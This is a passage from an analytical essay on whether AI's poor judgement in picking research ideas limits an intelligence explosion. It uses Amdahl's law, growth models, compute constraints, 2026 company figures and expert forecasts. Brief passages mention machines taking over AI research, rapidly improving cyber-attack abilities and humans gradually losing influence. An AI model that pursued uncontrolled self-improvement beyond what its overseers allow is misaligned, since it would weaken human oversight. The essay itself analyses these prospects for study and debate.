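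## What a limit implies about an intelligence explosion

If AI systems stay poor at picking the best idea, that weakness will affect AI research as much as any other subject. An intelligence explosion requires AI to improve AI research, so a sceptic might expect the weakness to rule one out. Whether it does depends on how much of the research consists of picking ideas, and on whether anything else can replace good judgement.

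### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design even better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, quotes the passage.

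"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each machine might improve on the last by a smaller margin or take longer to design. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI speeds up its own development. They likewise point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

A sceptic about selection can object at an earlier step that Good's argument doesn't apply to a machine that can't tell the best idea from a typical one, since such a machine doesn't surpass people in every intellectual activity. But machines much weaker than Good's could start the feedback. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that AI agents, people, automated tests and computers can form the loop together, without any program having to rewrite itself. One of the sceptics in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI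 Safety* asked in 2022 why anybody would give an AI access to its own code, and couldn't think of a realistic way to train a system to improve itself. Companies have since let language models write much of the code they use to develop the next models, which requires only ordinary programming skill.

The vocabulary causes some confusion. METR (2026) notes that some people call any feedback from AI to AI research "recursive self-improvement", while others reserve the term for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for abilities that would become infinite in a finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the milder event in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or computing power, which is close to what "intelligence explosion" means here.

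### Which parts of AI research need good selection

| Part of the work | Harm done by poor selection | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Large | A bad choice may not become obvious for months |
| Having ideas | Small | A model can list many, though somebody has to sort them |
| Writing code | Small | Tests show whether a program works |
| Running experiments | Indirect | Every bad idea uses up computing power |
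| Judging results | Varies | Speed is easy to measure, the promise of a new direction isn't |

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, for example in making a finished model run faster, and least with new network designs. Some of the easily checked work has limited room for improvement. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip.

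In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) start from the common observation that AI agents now contribute to frontier research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. They compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot picking apples in an orchard. A hundred robots will clear the lower branches sooner than one, but they won't reach any higher.

### Speeding up part of the work

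Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the benefit of speeding up only part of a job. If a share f of the work goes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose coding and experiments take up 80 per cent of a project, and choosing questions and judging results take the other 20 per cent. If AI makes the first part 100 times as fast, the whole project goes 4.8 times as fast. However much AI speeds up the first part, the project can't go more than 5 times as fast, because the other 20 per cent still takes just as long. In this model, AI's poor selection is the reason that 20 per cent doesn't speed up.

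| Speed-up of coding and experiments | Choosing and judging unchanged | Choosing and judging twice as fast | Choosing and judging take twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 4.8 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 2.5 |

Once coding is fast, a modest improvement in judgement helps more than any further gain in coding. The last column shows what happens if AI produces so much material that people need longer to check it. Anthropic has a mild form of this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review of code has become the constraint there, which the company calls a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

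A fivefold speed-up would still be enormous, since it would fit five years of research into one, but it would happen only once. The formula treats f and s as fixed, so it cannot show whether better AI would speed up the research again.

### When better software speeds up research

A second model includes that loop. It assumes that the level of AI software, A, depends on all the research done so far, R:

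A = R^r

It also assumes that the amount of research done each month is proportional to A, because better software does more of it. The exponent r measures how well research pays off. Doubling A means multiplying R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the software doing the research is now twice as good. Each doubling therefore takes longer or shorter than the last by a factor of:

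2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^((1 − r)/r)

If r is above 1, the factor is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Each doubling's length compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 7.6 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
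| 0.8 | 1.19 | 24 months | 57 months | 25 years |

Poor selection can enter this model in three ways, with very different results. In the first, a machine always wastes half its effort on bad ideas. Every doubling then takes twice as long, but with r at 1.2 each still takes only 0.89 times as long as the last, so the explosion is delayed but not prevented.

The handicap might also grow, for instance if the obvious improvements run out and the remaining good ideas are harder to recognise. With r at 1.2, later doublings of A take longer than earlier ones if the useful share of the machine's effort shrinks by more than about 11 per cent with each doubling.

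Finally, machines might be unable to select ideas at all, leaving people to do it. The ceiling from Amdahl's law then applies inside the loop. Research speeds up to five times its original pace and stays there, after which each doubling takes 1.78 times as long as the last, even with r at 1.2. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. To rule out an explosion because AI selects ideas poorly, a sceptic therefore has to show that this weakness gets worse as AI improves, or that AI can't select ideas at all.

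The model also leaves out the extra revenue that better AI earns, which buys more chips. If r is only 0.8 but each doubling of A also brings in enough investment to pay for 30 per cent more research, each doubling takes 0.91 times as long as the last, so progress still accelerates. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the general point that progress can speed up in calendar time even as further improvements require more and more work.

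At the other extreme, the model goes wrong when r is above 1. With r at 1.2, it predicts infinitely many doublings within about nine years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) shows that growth can't become infinite in this way unless the time for one trip round the loop rapidly approaches zero, and developers need time to train and test each new model. Ord identifies a neglected class of growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. For example, if AI became twice as good in one month, four times as good again in the next and eight times in the third, it would be 64 times as good after three months. If that pattern continued, its level would still be finite on every date. A minimum time per trip therefore rules out the mathematical singularity, but not a very fast acceleration.

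### Cheap trials and scarce computing power

A system with poor judgement could make up for it by trying more ideas, but in AI research every trial uses computing power. Suppose a company has enough computing power for 100 full-scale experiments, and that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, compared with one in fifty of an AI system's. The researcher would find 20 improvements and the system would find 2, however fast it thinks.

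Small-scale trials can change this. Suppose each one costs a hundredth as much as a full experiment, and the system tries 2,000 ideas for the price of 20 full experiments. If 40 of the ideas are good, and the trials pass all of those and 5 per cent of the bad ones, 138 ideas remain. The company can afford full tests of 80 of them.

| Improvements found | No small trials | Small trials pass 5% of bad ideas | Small trials pass 50% of bad ideas |
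|---|---|---|---|
| AI system (1 idea in 50 works) | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Researcher (1 idea in 5 works) | 20 | 67 | 27 |

If its small trials are accurate, the system overtakes a researcher who has none, but it gains almost nothing from inaccurate trials. Good judgement remains valuable in every column, although no person would come up with 2,000 ideas as quickly as a machine.

So the question is how well small experiments predict large ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Gundlach and others that efficiency in the first stage of training improves 1.5-fold a year for small models but 2.5-fold for the largest. If that is right, some of the best ideas show their value only at full scale, and small experiments would miss them.

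Developers already use a lot of computing power for experiments. By another estimate in the same collection, OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Two economists tried to measure whether extra researchers can replace extra computing power, but their results were inconclusive. The world's AI computing capacity is doubling about every seven months, though local opposition led companies to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

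Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* that an explosion might not need new hardware. AI could become far more capable on existing chips through better network designs, training methods, data and surrounding software. That answers sceptics who ask whether AI could build better chips fast enough, but researchers would still need existing chips to test the improvements. The argument is strongest if each improvement also reduces the computing power that experiments need, because the same chips can then run more of them.

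### What the companies report

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures about its own work. *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code Anthropic adopted in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. Code per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Progress hasn't necessarily risen as much, because models can write long programs where short ones would do.

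In a later index covering research as a whole, Anthropic estimates that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research as of August, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Leading means doing the work with only high-level supervision from people. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. It found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress, which Amdahl's law helps to reconcile with the 26 per cent figure. Even if that share of the work took no time, research overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. The real gain may be larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead.

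In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The writer Ramez Naam judged OpenAI's results on real research tasks to be flat.

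OpenAI's staff are using AI more. A chart from the company's report, which Willison (2026) reproduces on his blog, shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from close to zero in February to about $150 in June and roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that employees gained access to GPT-6 Astra in late July. But spending is an input, and the chart doesn't show how many of the extra experiments were worth running.

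Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models released in 2025 did better than the people half of the time, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. If the comparison was fair, it contradicts the claim that machines can't tell a better idea from a worse one in this field. But a model that does well on separate decisions may not be able to choose a line of research and stick to it for a year. The model's advantage may also depend on how people selected and scored the decisions.

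All of these figures come from companies that sell AI, and outsiders can't check most of them. Independent evidence is less favourable. The agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues did the engineering for two research projects but failed at the research. Cunningham and colleagues report that in the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to optimise a piece of software, but solve few complex debugging problems. Sienicki and Sienicki add that AI's growing share of research work doesn't by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement. That would require each round of improvements to make the next one easier.

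### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop with the Epoch Capabilities Index. They ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on the index, and call that gain x. Progress sustains its own acceleration if:

(return to research) × x × (index points gained from better algorithms) > 1

For the return to research, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency here means how little computing power a given level of ability takes. It tripled every year according to one estimate, and they assume that research effort tripled too, so the ratio is 1. For the last term, they use the finding that a 2.7-fold increase in computing power raises a model's score by about 6.5 points, and assume that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency does the same. The condition becomes:

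1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

One extra point would have to make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so the test is whether switching to Opus 4.8 made Anthropic's research that much more productive.

They have almost no direct evidence about x, so they make a rough estimate. Between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, the best Claude models gained 16 points. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the end, Anthropic's engineers said it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

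The economists think the engineers' figure is probably too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR estimated their own gain at 1.4-fold to twofold. Research also requires more than labour. One estimate puts salaries at a third of its cost. If that is right, and the share of cost reflects how much labour matters, a fourfold gain in people's productivity increases total research effort only about 1.6-fold, or 3 per cent per point.

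But the threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. The researchers list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, so the 9 per cent figure would be high enough. However, research effort may also have been growing faster in the period the tenfold estimate describes, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

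On this calculation, the best available figures show no clear sign of a self-sustaining acceleration but don't rule one out. In the METR note, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues believe x has been rising. Todd reviewed the evidence in spring 2026 in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and thought that Anthropic's latest models might mark the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell.

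### A narrow explosion

Even a strong feedback loop might not improve every ability. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with finding better algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to keep running. The researchers consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, with rapid progress in software, mathematics and other fields where results are easy to check, and slow progress in messier fields.

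*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, gives a reason to expect the gap to persist. It argues that nobody becomes good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise them, because in most cases the data don't exist. More efficient learning can't make up for missing data, and simulation doesn't help much because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand. This strengthens the sceptic's point about selection, since the machine lacks both the judgement and the means of acquiring it.

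The argument is persuasive for surgery or diplomacy, where practice involves real patients and governments, but weaker for anything a computer can test. A system that learns quickly may also need very little practice. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might discover learning methods efficient enough to turn narrow progress into broad progress.

A narrow intelligence explosion would be awkward for the capability-limits argument. Sceptics could point to many ordinary jobs that machines still did badly, while the machines' ability to attack computer networks improved very quickly. Humans could also gradually lose influence without any explosion.

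### Forecasts and disagreements

In September 2026 more than 20 researchers published a joint warning, including the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises their argument. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today. Companies can copy AI systems and run the copies in parallel, so automation could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, and the copies would help build better successors. The researchers believe this could compress years of progress into months or less. They also think preliminary evidence suggests that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate.

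Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, reports that the researchers call an intelligence explosion far from certain and name four things that could prevent one: limited computing power, difficulties with automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs. According to Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, some tentative extrapolations in their paper predict that AI will automate months-long research projects by the middle of 2028. All the researchers wrote in a personal capacity, though several work for companies that would profit from the automation they describe.

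An argument that counts copies of a model as workers is vulnerable to the sceptic's objection. A million people differ in their training and hunches, so some will back an idea that everybody else rejects, but a million copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots. If they all misjudge a promising idea, none of them will pursue it, however many programs they write. Developers can reduce this problem by giving the copies different instructions or by using several models. How well that works is an empirical question, and it matters more to the prospect of an intelligence explosion than the number of copies does.

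Others have given more specific dates. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that hundreds of millions of AI systems could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes machines taking over AI research during 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human help would exist by the end of 2028. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* is more restrained. It forecasts that AI will make research engineering at the leading companies perhaps twice as fast by early 2027, and that Anthropic's bolder prediction will have proved wrong by the middle of that year.

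Broader surveys give lower or vaguer figures. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert saw a 20 per cent chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster saw an 8 per cent chance. The study measured progress by the growth of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. In a 2023 survey of machine-learning researchers, cited in the Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, 53 per cent thought an explosion at least as likely as not. The question described AI automating most research and development, with technological progress becoming more than ten times as fast within five years. This concerns the strength of the feedback, so the answers are poor evidence about when it might begin. The institute campaigns on AI risk, and the survey predates the coding agents that are central to the present debate.

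In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades rather than suddenly, because people and organisations adopt new technology slowly. Slow adoption would not stop an intelligence explosion inside a single company, where engineers already use each new model within days. But Narayanan and Kapoor also observe that AI researchers have long concentrated on popular ideas and neglected others, including neural networks for many years. If machines trained on that research have the same bias, automation could produce far more papers without many new directions.

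Experts were similarly divided at a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Some saw the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation was coming, while others saw it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. All the figures that the companies have published since are compatible with both views, because a system that leads a quarter of the work might be a powerful tool or an early step towards replacing human researchers.

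Cunningham and colleagues list the data that would help decide between these views. Companies could publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and AI labour, and what share of their technical advances AI produces. They could also give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more computing power and compare the results. That experiment would be expensive, so the economists suggest using AI labour in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers or twice as much computing power.
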